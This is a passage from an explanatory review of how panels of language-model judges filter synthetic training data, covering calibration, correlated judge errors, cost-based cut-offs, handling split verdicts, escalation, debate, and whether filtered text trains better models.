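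A filter's developer usually cares more about the share of bad texts among those kept. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) presents a method that controls that share directly, on average over repeated samples. In its tests, a cut-off based on models' own confidence let through more errors than permitted, while the conformal method stayed within the limit. A few hundred labelled outputs were generally enough for the method to keep a useful number of good ones.

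*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) applies a similar limit to labels written by AI. With an error limit of 5% on a set of coding problems, it could keep all of one model's output, while an older method with a guarantee kept only 1%. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) adapts conformal prediction to synthetic data itself. It chooses the cut-off so that

P(bad texts kept ≤ *ρ*) ≥ 1 − *α*,

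where *ρ* is the number of bad texts that the developer will tolerate in each batch of generated candidates. All three methods lose their guarantee if the generator changes and the labelled texts no longer represent its output.

### Whether more judges give better probabilities

Developers who have labels can use them to pick the best few judges or to calibrate a larger panel. Li compared the two options on four benchmarks in which judges choose the better of two answers. Li set the weights and fit the beta calibration on half of the items, tested the result on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

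| Benchmark | Items | Judges | Log loss, best five judges | Log loss, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Before calibration, the best five judges did better than the full panel. On JudgeBench, their log loss was 0.589 against 1.224, and their accuracy was 79.3% against 73.9%. After calibration, the full panel had the lower log loss on all four benchmarks. Li concludes that developers should keep weak judges as long as their votes add information that calibration can use.

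Part of the theory behind this holds whether or not the judges err independently. An ideal forecaster who knows the true probability for every pattern of votes can't do worse with an extra judge, because the forecaster can ignore the extra vote. But Li also proves a bound on errors that does need independence. For 38 judges who are each right 70% of the time, the bound puts the error rate of the best weighted vote below 2%. On JudgeBench, the weighted vote of the 38 real judges was wrong on 26% of items.

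The experimental results also look too good. Each wrong verdict adds at least 0.69 to the total log loss, so an average of 0.016 means at most 2.3% of verdicts were wrong. Yet a plain majority vote of the same judges was right on only 70.4% of JudgeBench. In another of Li's tests, beta calibration raised the accuracy of that majority vote to 100%. Rescaling a single score could hardly do this if each of the two answers were correct about half of the time. It could if the data recorded each vote as "correct" or "incorrect", so that the right label was always "correct". Calibration could then reach 100% by always predicting "correct", regardless of the votes.

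Li's description of how the added judges' votes were scored fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the small differences in the table may reflect only how extreme each panel's raw scores were, and they don't show that large panels give better probabilities.

Even if the results hold, they provide little evidence about a panel of three. Many of Li's judges were reward models, which are trained to score answers and usually cost less to run than a large model that writes out its reasoning. Few developers would pay for 38 language-model verdicts on every synthetic text. In the test closest to a small panel, Li kept one judge from each of nine families and searched all 511 possible subsets. The chosen subsets averaged 4.5 judges and did as well as all nine.

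Li's conclusion is compatible with the earlier finding that extra judges add little accuracy, because log loss and accuracy measure different things. Suppose a panel gives every text in a group an 80% chance of being good, and 80% of them are good. An extra judge then splits the group into two halves, one 95% good and the other 65% good. The best guess for every text is still "good", so accuracy stays at 80%, but the average log loss falls from 0.50 to 0.42. A developer with a cut-off of 90% would now keep the first half instead of discarding every text.

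### Why a full table needs so many labels

To benefit from every judge, a developer would ideally estimate a separate probability for each pattern of votes, where a pattern records how each judge voted. Three yes-or-no judges produce 8 patterns, and seven produce 128. If the seven judges can also declare a tie, there are 2,187 patterns, and if each instead gives a score from 1 to 5, there are 78,125. Many patterns will never appear in a few hundred labelled texts.

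*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* compared such tables with simpler methods, which give each judge a weight or average the votes before calibrating. It used seven judges, four datasets and between 20 and 800 labels for fitting. The table method estimated each pattern's probability as

(*N* × share good in the pattern + 0.5 × share good overall) / (*N* + 0.5),

where *N* is the number of labelled texts with that pattern. For patterns it had never seen, it used the overall share. This formula trusts small counts quite heavily. If 70% of texts are good overall and a pattern has appeared twice, both times on good texts, its probability is already 94%.

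The researchers measured the squared error of the probabilities on separate test items. The simpler methods did better than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of these the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The largest gap was on LLMBar with 300 labels, where the error was 0.186 for the simpler methods and 0.203 for the table. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the two were almost equal at 0.232 and 0.233. Neither was much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

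The table method could use fewer than seven judges, and on average it used between 1.5 and 4.1. Its errors were larger on every dataset when it used all seven. This supports keeping a panel small if the developer wants to count patterns directly.

The study also casts more doubt on Li's figures. A log loss of 0.012 on LLMBar implies a squared error of at most 0.012, about a fifteenth of the 0.186 the simpler methods reached there. Li's panel was larger and included other judges, but the gap is very large. In the finite-calibration study, every comparison appeared in both orders, so a method that always predicted the same side could not score well.

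A table is more accurate than simpler methods when the meaning of one vote depends on the others. The researchers constructed data in which the correct label depended on a six-way interaction between the judges, so no single judge's vote was informative on its own. With 16 labels, 77% of the test items had vote patterns that did not appear in the labeled data, and the table's error was 0.224. Once the labels covered every pattern, its error fell to 0.061, well below that of the simpler methods. None of the four real datasets showed much interaction of this kind.

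When a moderate number of labels is available, the study suggests using a quarter of them to rank the judges, half to fit the probabilities and a quarter to choose between methods. With three judges and a few hundred labels, a developer can reasonably try both a weighted vote and the eight-pattern table, and keep the table only if it does clearly better on the labels reserved for choosing.

### Correcting a bias that all the judges share

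Calibration can lower the probability assigned to a unanimous pass, but it can't identify which of those texts passed for bad reasons. If all three judges favor long answers, a long bad text and a short good one may get the same votes. Two recent methods are designed to separate quality from such shared biases.

CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, treats each judge's score as a mixture of the text's quality and other shared influences, such as length. It estimates these hidden factors from how the judges' scores vary together. By default, it labels the factor with the strongest influence across the panel as quality. If the judges agree mainly because they favor long answers, CARE could label length as quality. The researchers suggest using a small human-graded sample when this is a risk.

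One of CARE's two versions had the best accuracy on five of the six classification and preference datasets. On a set of summaries, the better version reached 81.4%, compared with 60.0% for a majority vote. But the versions can differ widely. On SHP, a set of online answers, one scored 69.5% and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote. The panels had 11 to 20 judges. The method probably wouldn't work with three, because their three pairwise correlations are too few to separate quality from even one shared bias.

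Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that agreement alone can't show which factor is quality. In their simplest model, swapping the quality and bias factors leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so even unlimited votes would not tell the two apart.

Their solution is to have a program or a language model rewrite some of the texts, changing only the length, the formatting or the order of the answers. The same judges then score both versions. Since the quality should not have changed, any consistent change in the scores points to a bias. The method reduces the parts of the scores that change most after rewriting, then gives less weight to judges whose scores change strongly.

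This gave the best result on 11 of 12 datasets. The exception was CivilComments, a set of online comments, where CARE did better by 0.8 points. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 59.6% for the better version of CARE and 51.7% for a majority vote. The average gain over the strongest alternative was 2.2 points on the six datasets with two possible answers. Shin and Sala used 32 pairs for each kind of rewrite, so the method adds little judging compared with grading a large dataset.

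If a rewrite accidentally changes a text's quality, the correction removes part of the signal that the filter's developer wants. The method also finds only the biases that the rewrites expose, not factual errors that all the judges share. The rewriting needs no human labels, but choosing the kinds of rewrite and the strength of the correction does. The output is a score, which the developer still has to calibrate to get a probability.

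Ba and colleagues use similar changes to find unreliable verdicts, but don't correct them. They swap the order of the answers or make the rubric stricter, and also check whether each judge's confidence fits what the other judges' responses predict. In one Chatbot Arena contest, all the judges chose the same wrong answer, but their confidence changed unusually strongly when the order was reversed. Ba and colleagues combine these checks into a risk score, which ranked errors better than four simpler measures on all five datasets, including among verdicts on which at least 80% of judges agreed. The score ranks texts by risk but doesn't give the probability that each one is bad.

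### Choosing the probability above which to keep a text

The right cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that a text is good, keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a bad text kept. Discarding it has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a good text lost. Keeping is cheaper when

*p* > cost of a bad text kept / (cost of a bad text kept + cost of a good text lost).

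If keeping a bad text does twice as much harm as losing a good one, the cut-off is 2/3, or 67%. The table applies this cut-off to the correlated example. The last column shows what a developer who wrongly assumed independent errors would do.

| Cost of a bad text kept, relative to a good text lost | Cut-off | Passes needed | Passes needed if assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
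| 2 times | 67% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 9 times | 90% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 times | 95% | no pattern is enough | 3 of 3 |

In this example, a majority vote is the best rule only if keeping a bad text does between about 0.6 and 1.6 times as much harm as discarding a good one. If it does more harm than that, the developer should require all three judges to pass the text. At 20 times the harm, even a unanimous pass isn't reliable enough, so the developer needs better evidence, such as a trusted reference for the judges or a human reader's judgment.

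The losses from discarding a good text or keeping a bad one are hard to estimate. Chang and colleagues paid about 2.4 cents for each transcript pair that survived their filter, which gives a rough price for replacing a good pair. But the replacement has to pass the same filter and may also be bad, and a rare kind of text can be worth much more than it costs to generate. The harm from a bad text depends on whether it ends up in a small test set or among millions of training examples.

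Some developers set a target precision instead of costs. They can rank the texts by probability and keep adding the next best until the average probability of the kept texts falls to the target. This can let in texts that a cost-based cut-off would reject. In the correlated example, a target of 88% lets in every 2–1 pass, although only 62% of them are good, because the many unanimous passes keep the average up.

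The probabilities change with the generator, but the cut-off stays the same if the costs do. To update the probabilities, the developer multiplies each pattern's odds by the new odds that a text in the raw pool is good, then divides by the old odds. Suppose the share of good texts falls from 70% to 30%, while the judges' acceptance rates for good and bad texts stay the same. In the correlated example, the probability that a unanimously passed text is good then drops from 94% to 74%. A developer who needs 90% would have to reject all the text until the generator improved or the judges had better evidence.

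## What to do when the judges split

In the 10,000-text example with correlated errors, the three judges split on 2,306 texts, about half of them good. Discarding them all would lose 16% of the good texts, while keeping every 2–1 pass would let in about 475 bad ones. The developer can't do better using the vote count alone, and so has to find out why the judges disagree.

### Why judges disagree

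*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) includes exchanges between judges that show how different the causes of a split can be. Its system writes training examples for small models that check whether a chatbot or an AI agent follows a particular rule. Two GPT-5-mini judges, one told to be lenient and the other strict, decide whether each example fits its intended label.

One rule required a set reply if a user "repeats or rephrases the same message" three times. In the generated chat, a user asked whether adding more bets to a combined bet raises the payout, then whether it lowers the payout, and then whether removing bets lowers it. One judge counted these as the same message and the other didn't. After reading each other's arguments, they swapped verdicts. More judging won't settle this, because the rule is unclear about whether questions with opposite meanings count as the same message. The developer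 has to decide what the rule means, add that to the rubric and grade the affected texts again.

Another split occurred because one judge was stricter than the other. The judges had to decide whether a chatbot's explanation of how certain ingredients strengthen flu vaccines was health advice. The lenient judge applied the label, as it did in other borderline cases, while the strict judge applied it only to actual recommendations. In a larger panel, a developer can recognise this cause when the same judge keeps dissenting in the same direction. Giving each judge its own cut-off removes many such splits.

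A dissenting judge may also have found a real error. In one case, an AI agent's plan for counting the edits to a Wikipedia page relied on the site's programming interface, which was not on the list of permitted tools. One of the two judges objected, and the other changed its verdict after reading the objection. The objection was more useful than the vote because anyone could check it against the list. In a panel of three, a majority vote might have overruled the only judge that noticed the error.

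Judges can split even when they almost agree, for example when the cut-off is 7 and their scores are 7, 7 and 6. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that judges' scores vary so much between runs that they can be almost arbitrary in the worst case. A developer can run the same judges again on a text with such a narrow split. If their verdicts flip, the text is probably close to the cut-off, and the developer can average the scores across runs.

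### When people disagree too

For some texts, more than one verdict is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons. The text can be ambiguous because the grader lacks context, such as who is speaking to whom. The rubric can also be vague, such as one that asks whether a comment is toxic without fully defining "toxic".

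Suppose ten people grade a joke and five call it toxic. That split could come from five people who are sure it is toxic and five who are sure it isn't, or from ten people who find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which answers graders found reasonable unless graders have instructions for what to do when several seem right. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per text with such instructions was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without them.

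Letting each judge answer "maybe" would also help a panel, because it would separate the texts a judge finds unclear from those it firmly accepts or rejects. The developer can then decide how to treat the unclear texts. For a dataset of harmless conversations, they might discard anything that is toxic on a reasonable reading.

Forced choices can also lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. In a toxicity test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came second to last. When Guerdan and colleagues compared the judges with all the answers people would have found reasonable, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. In the published version of the paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse.

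The toxicity result depends on an assumed share of people who chose the combined category "not toxic" or "hard to say" but would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers had to assume this share because the original data contained only forced choices. In a test with five judges, Claude remained the best choice if the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was best at 30% and 40%.

Model judges seem less reliable on texts that divide people. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests and compared the average ratings with scores from four judges, including GPT-4o. The judges' scores tracked the human average less closely on the responses people disagreed about most and on those of similar quality.

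Some of that drop would occur even with a good judge, because small errors can change the order of average ratings that are close together. The most disputed groups were also small, from about 15 to 120 responses. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the paper's main claim, that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, but does not test the result about judges. A developer should at least not assume that a 2–1 vote among models means that a third of people would object.

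### Sending contested labels to an expert

*SynthAVE*, a project at Amazon, used a panel to decide which synthetic texts an expert should check. A generator wrote 12,726 product listings in four languages, each with a claim about the product, and labelled each claim correct, incorrect or unknown based on the listing. If a listing mentions a "silver finish", the claim that the product is silver is correct, the claim that it is black is incorrect, and the claim that it weighs 1.2 kg is unknown.

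Seven models from different companies then judged every claim, each with three different prompts. These 21 judge configurations produced 267,246 verdicts. The judging cost $290.50 in total, or about 2.3 cents per product. The most common verdict became the panel's label.

The researchers accepted the label without review for the 11,310 products on which the panel and the generator agreed. An expert chose the final label for the other 1,416 (11.1%). The published counts imply that the expert sided with the panel 786 times, with the generator 470 times and with neither 160 times, so the panel was right on only 56% of the contested products.

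The paper reports 98.0% precision for the panel at detecting bad labels, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. If a contested label counts as a detection, the generator was wrong in 946 of 1,416 cases, a precision of 67%. That is still good enough for choosing which cases an expert should read.

An expert reviewed 400 accepted labels and overturned 12 of the 300 on which some judges had dissented (4.0%) and none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. About 59% of the accepted products had at least one dissenting verdict, so the researchers estimated that 2.4% of all accepted labels were wrong.

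A second expert graded the same 400 items without seeing the first expert's labels, but the published results conflict. The two experts reportedly agreed on 395 items, and the second reportedly disagreed with the panel on only five. If 395 labels matched, the second expert must have shared at least seven of the first expert's 12 corrections, and so must have disagreed with the panel on at least seven items.

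The researchers estimate from the first expert's results that the generator's labels were 90.5% accurate and that the expert's review of the contested products raised accuracy to 97.9%. The same figures can be used to estimate how accurate the labels would be if those products were handled in two other ways.

| Treatment of the 1,416 contested products | Products kept | Estimated label accuracy |
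|---|---|---|
| Keep the generator's label | 12,726 | 90.5% |
| Use the panel's label | 12,726 | 92.9% |
| Discard the product | 11,310 | 97.6% |
| Use the expert's label | 12,726 | 97.9% |

Discarding the contested products would have given almost the same accuracy as the expert's review. The review mainly let the researchers keep 1,416 difficult products with better labels. The 97.9% figure also holds only if the expert was right about all of them.

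### How much agreement is enough

The share of judges behind the winning label was a useful guide to its accuracy.

| Judges that gave the winning label | Products | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 172 | 65.1% |
| 50–70% | 1,198 | 79.5% |
| 70–85% | 1,398 | 91.1% |
| Over 85%, but not all | 5,346 | about 97.8% |
| All 21 | 4,612 | 100% |

These figures are somewhat too high. The researchers counted the panel's label as correct whenever it matched the generator's, so the panel could be marked wrong only on products where the two disagreed. This also affects the claim that no single judge beat the panel. The best judge scored 92.1% and the panel 95.2%, but the panel was automatically marked correct on 89% of the products. A judge that correctly disagreed with the panel on one of those products would have been marked wrong.

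The audit suggests that about 268 of the accepted labels were wrong. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy to 93.1%. If the best judge gave the right label on half of them and the wrong accepted label on the other half, its score would stay at 92.1%, and the panel's lead would shrink from 3.1 points to 1.0. To overtake the panel, the judge would have to be right on nearly three-quarters of them, which seems unlikely because most judges probably got them wrong.

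But the audit's margin of error is wide. The rate of wrong labels among accepted products with some dissent could be as high as 6.2%, in which case the best judge would need to be right on slightly less than half of them. The panel probably beat every individual judge, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the three-point gap.

The panel also needed many judges for this result. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more correlated between prompts for the same model (0.53) than between different models (0.34). Three models with one prompt each had an average accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. A developer who can afford only a few judges is therefore better off using different models than several prompts for one model.

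### Why the unanimous labels look safer here

In *SynthAVE*, the expert found no errors among 100 unanimous labels, whereas Kohli found that 9.1% of unanimous verdicts on MNLI were wrong. The difference between the tasks probably explains some of this gap. A judge in *SynthAVE* only has to check whether a listing supports a specific claim, and people disagree about that less often than about whether one sentence implies another, which is the question in MNLI.

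The audited labels had also passed another check, because the generator's label matched the panel's. Suppose a unanimous panel is wrong 9.1% of the time, the generator is wrong 9.5% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only about 1% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong, even if they always chose the same wrong label when both were wrong. Their errors are probably somewhat related, since a confusing listing can mislead both, but a label they agree on is still safer than the panel's verdict alone. A filter gets this protection only if the generator had to produce a specific label or answer that the judges can check without being shown it first.

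Finding no errors in a sample of 100 doesn't rule out an error rate of about 3%, which would mean nearly 140 wrong labels among the 4,612 unanimous ones. At that rate, an expert would still find no errors in about one sample out of 20.

### Discarding, weighting or reviewing

Discarding the texts that split the judges takes the least work, and it makes sense when the generator can easily replace them. In *SynthAVE*, discarding every contested product would have lost about 4% of the correctly labelled ones. This can do more harm than losing the same number at random, because hard examples may be especially useful for training.

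Developers can instead keep a split text but give it less weight in training. In the correlated example, a text with a 2–1 pass has a 62% chance of being good, so it might count 0.62 times as much as a unanimously passed text. Bad texts would then make up 9.6% of the total weight, compared with 11.4% if the 2–1 passes had full weight and 5.9% if developers discarded them. The lower weight reduces the influence of good and bad split texts equally.

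Weights make more sense when people themselves disagree. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, a developer can train a classifier to predict 60% instead of "yes". That percentage should come from people, because the votes of a few models may not match it. In a test set, however, a question with a doubtful answer can make a correct model look wrong.

Human review works well when the panel has narrowed down the choice. In *SynthAVE*, an expert found errors in two out of three contested labels, but in only one out of 25 accepted labels that had some dissent. Reviewing more of the accepted labels would therefore have taken far more checks per correction. If the split comes from a vague rubric or a difference in values, though, one expert can only add another opinion, so the developer needs several people or a clearer policy.

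When the judges split, adding a similar judge helps less than adding one whose errors are independent. In the correlated example, a text with a 2–1 pass has a 62% probability of being good. If a fourth judge similar to the other three passes the text, the probability rises to 69%, and if it fails the text, the probability drops to 47%. A fourth judge with the same acceptance rates but independent errors would move the probability to 83% with a pass or 19% with a fail. An extra judge is therefore more useful if it has something the others lacked, such as a trusted source.

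A model's general reputation doesn't reliably predict whether it will catch errors. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page about Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, reports that models with high Elo ratings from head-to-head contests were not necessarily good at rejecting invalid feedback. For errors that only a few judges catch, a minority veto like the one in that study may work better than a tie-breaking vote.

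### Escalating with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that calls a stronger judge only when a cheaper one's confidence is too low. The task was to choose the better of two summaries or two chatbot answers. Mistral-7B judged first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. If no judge's confidence was high enough, the system gave no verdict.

The researchers measured each judge's confidence by prompting it up to five times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the probabilities it gave to each answer. This worked better than asking the judge how sure it was. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy fell from 21.5 points to 9.5.

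The system sets each judge's confidence cut-off from about 500 human labels. It starts with a very strict cut-off and lowers it gradually. At each step, it calculates an upper limit for how often the judge would disagree with people on new items, and it stops before that limit exceeds the developer's target. Suppose the developer accepts 10% disagreement, and the judge's confidence meets the cut-off on 300 labelled items. If the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them, the upper limit is about 9%, so the cut-off is acceptable. If it disagrees on 25, the observed rate is 8.3%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the cut-off is too low.

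Jung and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random splits of the data. The system met its target in at least 90% of them, as it should have.

| | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 90% | 85% |
| Items that received a verdict | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Runs that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Runs that met the target, GPT-4 without the upper limit | 47.5% | 54.4% |

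The upper limit matters because the lowest GPT-4 cut-off that met the target on the labelled sample missed the target on new items about half the time (last row).

The items on which the judges reached no verdict were also somewhat harder for people. In a separate check, human annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on these items and 90.2% on the others. People still mostly agreed on the undecided items, so many of them probably had a clear answer that the judges missed.

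With one prompt per judge, the system cost about a third less than using GPT-4 on every chatbot answer. With five prompts, it cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 call per item, but the share of items with a verdict rose only from 60.9% to 63.2%, so a developer could reasonably start with one prompt.

The guarantee limits errors among all verdicts, so a filter's developer should calculate the upper limit on errors from the passes alone. Undecided texts are also a problem in large datasets. If 40% of a million synthetic texts received no verdict, no team could read all 400,000, and the developer would have to discard most of them.

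### Letting the judges debate

Debate lets judges respond to each other's reasons. In *BARRED*, an extra model called the advocate defends the intended label and never changes its position. Two judges first grade the example separately. If either rejects the label, both read the arguments and vote again. The example passes only if both judges accept the label. Otherwise the generator rewrites it in response to the objections, and the system discards it if it still fails after a fixed number of attempts.

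Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each task and used them to train small models. In a test of the checking procedure, a model trained on the debated examples was right on 85% of the human-checked test cases, compared with 58% for a model trained on unchecked examples and 53% for one trained on examples that a single model had generated, criticised and revised.

This is good evidence for checking and rewriting the examples, but not for debate in particular. The researchers didn't test a version in which two judges vote without debating and send their objections to the generator. In almost 70% of 1,350 debates on one task, both judges accepted the intended label immediately, so a plain vote would have given the same result. The generator, advocate and judges were also all the same model, so they could easily share a misconception. An advocate that never concedes might even persuade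 a judge to drop a correct objection.

Scale AI, which sells training data, tested debate on expert-level questions. Two models solved each problem separately and debated if they disagreed with each other or with the proposed answer, and a third model gave the verdict. The company reports that this caught 82% of wrong answers on its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. Here too, the company didn't compare debate with a plain vote among the same models.

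Debate also wrongly flagged more correct answers, raising that rate by an average of 29 percentage points across the company's tests. If 900 of 1,000 answers were correct and these rates held, debate would catch 59 more wrong answers but flag 261 more correct ones. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged answers, as at Scale AI. A filter that discarded them would lose more than four extra correct answers for each extra wrong one it removed.

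## Whether filtered text trains better models

A panel can keep mostly good texts and still produce a poor training set. In *SynthAVE*, discarding contested products made the labels more accurate, but a model trained on them would not necessarily be better.

Filtering can cancel its own benefit in several ways. It leaves less text to train on, and it often removes hard or unusual examples because judges disagree more about those. If the judges are biased toward long, confident answers, the trained model will also learn to write that way, whether or not such answers are better.

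A fair test compares equal amounts of filtered and randomly chosen text. Suppose a filter keeps 6,000 of 10,000 texts. A model trained on the 6,000 and one trained on all 10,000 differ in both the quality and the amount of their data. A third model, trained on a random 6,000, separates the two effects. If the model trained on filtered text performs better than the third model but not better than the one trained on all 10,000, the filter chooses well but removes too much, and the developer can fix that by generating more text.

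### One, two and three judges

In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of judges while trying to improve RoBERTa-base, a small model that, like Kohli's judges, decides whether one sentence implies another. Llama 4 Scout wrote new sentence pairs, and the researchers kept those that RoBERTa got wrong but whose intended label every judge accepted. They started with Gemma 3 27B as the only judge, then added Qwen3-32B and Phi-4. They also repeated the test with three much smaller judges.

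| Judges that had to agree | Examples kept, larger judges | Accuracy | Examples kept, small judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,147 | 91.02% | 17,982 | 89.74% |
| 2 | 9,312 | 91.49% | 11,436 | 90.21% |
| 3 | 6,438 | 92.13% | 7,905 | 90.96% |

It is unclear what the accuracy figures measure. The paper describes filtering the examples and then measuring accuracy "on the remaining items". Taken literally, this means that each row uses a different test set, so accuracy could rise because examples that more judges agree on are easier or better labelled, and the table would not be evidence about training.

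The researchers probably used one fixed test set, and the table probably counts training examples. The SNLI test set has only about 10,000 items, so the 16,147 examples can't be what remained of it after filtering. The paper's main results also give 92.13% as the accuracy on the SNLI test set after training on examples that all three judges had accepted.

The table seems to show that going from one judge to three raised accuracy by 1.1 points with 60% less generated data. A difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of test items alone, but the table gives only one result per panel, so some of it could be variation between training runs.

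In the main results, the corresponding model trained on unfiltered examples reached 91.55%. Filtering with one or two of the larger judges produced worse models than no filtering, as did filtering with all three small judges together. Only the full panel of larger judges did better than no filtering, by 0.58 points. Its advantage ranged from 0.07 to 2.04 points across three test sets and three ways of choosing examples for the generator's prompt. The substantial gains that Kazoom and colleagues report from even one small judge are gains only over RoBERTa's original 88.48%.

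The experiment also lacks a random control, such as a model trained on 6,438 examples drawn at random from those that no judge had checked. The amount of original training data is also uncertain, because the researchers mixed generated and original examples at a fixed ratio that the paper gives as 1:4 in some places and 4:1 in others. If the ratio stayed fixed, a stricter panel also reduced the number of original examples.

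### Filtered against random text

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) included the missing control, though with a single judge. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers to maths questions. For each filter tested, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 of the answers that the filter kept. The scores are averages over benchmarks in maths, code and science.

| Training data | Answers | All benchmarks | Maths only |
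|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Chosen at random | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Verified by a GPT model | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |

The model trained on the verified answers scored 1.6 points lower than the one trained on the random answers. The gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It may be because a judge can confirm answers to easy questions more often, which would leave fewer hard questions in the training set. Guha and colleagues found no answer filter in any subject that clearly beat keeping every answer, so they left filtering out of their final pipeline.

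Using language models to choose the questions did help. Keeping the code questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest improved average results by about 6% over random selection. Keeping the maths questions to which a model wrote the longest answers gave a gain of about 4%. These methods select for difficulty or answer length, whereas a typical panel selects for correctness.

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat also performed consistently better when trained on data that DeepSeek-V3 had selected for quality than when trained on randomly selected data. The advantage appeared mainly with small datasets. As the dataset grew, performance rose, fell as weaker examples came in, and recovered once there was enough data.

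Two other projects compared a single judge with no filter. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a model trained on 2,322 records of successful web tasks completed 41.5% of 381 test tasks. A model trained on all 2,999 records, including failures, completed 37.0%. The filtered set was smaller, so the amount of data doesn't explain the higher score. But the 4.5-point difference is within the margin of error, which is about 7 points if the two results are treated as independent.

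Patel and colleagues trained models on their synthetic instructions with and without the judging step and got mixed results. With the smaller of two source collections, judging raised the score on the standard version of MixEval, a mixed set of questions, from 30.1 to 31.7 but lowered the score on the hard version from 20.2 to 19.2. With the larger collection, both scores barely changed. Judging raised ratings for conversation from 2.6 to 2.8 and from 3.6 to 3.9. Another model probably gave those ratings, so the gains could partly reflect preferences it shares with the judges.

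Filtering may help most when the bad texts show behaviour the model should not copy, such as a failed attempt to use a website. It may help less with answers from a strong generator, which can reach a wrong result and still contain useful reasoning. None of these studies tests this explanation, and none compares models trained on equal amounts of unfiltered text, text filtered by one judge and text filtered by a panel.

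Random selection is also hard to beat in other research on choosing training data. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that it often did better than five methods that score examples by difficulty. But *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that selected subsets of 10% usually trained better models than the full datasets. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that a method based on similarity to the target tasks beat random selection, especially when it kept a small share of the data. These methods don't use a panel's verdict on quality, so the results are little evidence of whether such a verdict is useful.

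### When the cleanest data don't train the best model

*When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) compares five methods of selecting synthetic text in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. The researchers tested the methods on two classification tasks, identifying the topic of a news article and the sentiment of a social-media post. For each of the eight combinations of language and task, they used each method to select 64 texts from the same pool. They then added the same 64 human-labelled examples to each selection and trained the same classifier.

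The simplest selector took the first 64 texts. Another took those with the highest quality scores from a judge, Qwen2.5-32B. A third combined quality with complexity and diversity. The last two first checked whether text was copied from the test data, whether clues such as length gave away the label, and whether changing the topic or sentiment also changed the predicted label. One then filled the set at random, and the other ranked the remaining texts.

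Macro-F1 measures accuracy with equal weight for every class, and 1 is perfect.

| Selector | Labels the judge accepted | Diversity, 0–1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 texts | 76.7% | 0.593 | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality | 89.0% | 0.590 | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity | 86.9% | 0.649 | 0.128 |
| Checks, then random | 83.6% | 0.604 | 0.133 |
| Checks, then ranking | 90.4% | about 0.60 | 0.163 |

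Texts from the selector with the most accepted labels trained a slightly worse classifier than the first 64 texts did. The rank correlation between accepted labels and Macro-F1, calculated within each combination of language and task, averaged 0.04, so the number of accepted labels didn't help predict which set would train the best classifier.

The selector that ranked texts by judged quality had the best result. Its lead over the first 64 texts was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.093, so the study doesn't establish whether a judge's scores help or are useless.

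The correlation is also uncertain because, with only five selectors, unrelated rankings often produce large positive or negative correlations by chance. Averaging over eight combinations still leaves a margin of error of about 0.35. In three of the eight, most of the classifiers collapsed to the same score. Excluding those three combinations raised the correlation between the selectors' overall averages from 0.10 to 0.50.

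The classifiers were also very weak. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 0.17 if the three sentiments were equally common. Ha Xuan and colleagues used one judge, one generator and one random seed, and no human checked the synthetic texts. Their results are a good reason to test a filter by training a model, but they are too limited for predicting how a large panel-filtered dataset would perform.

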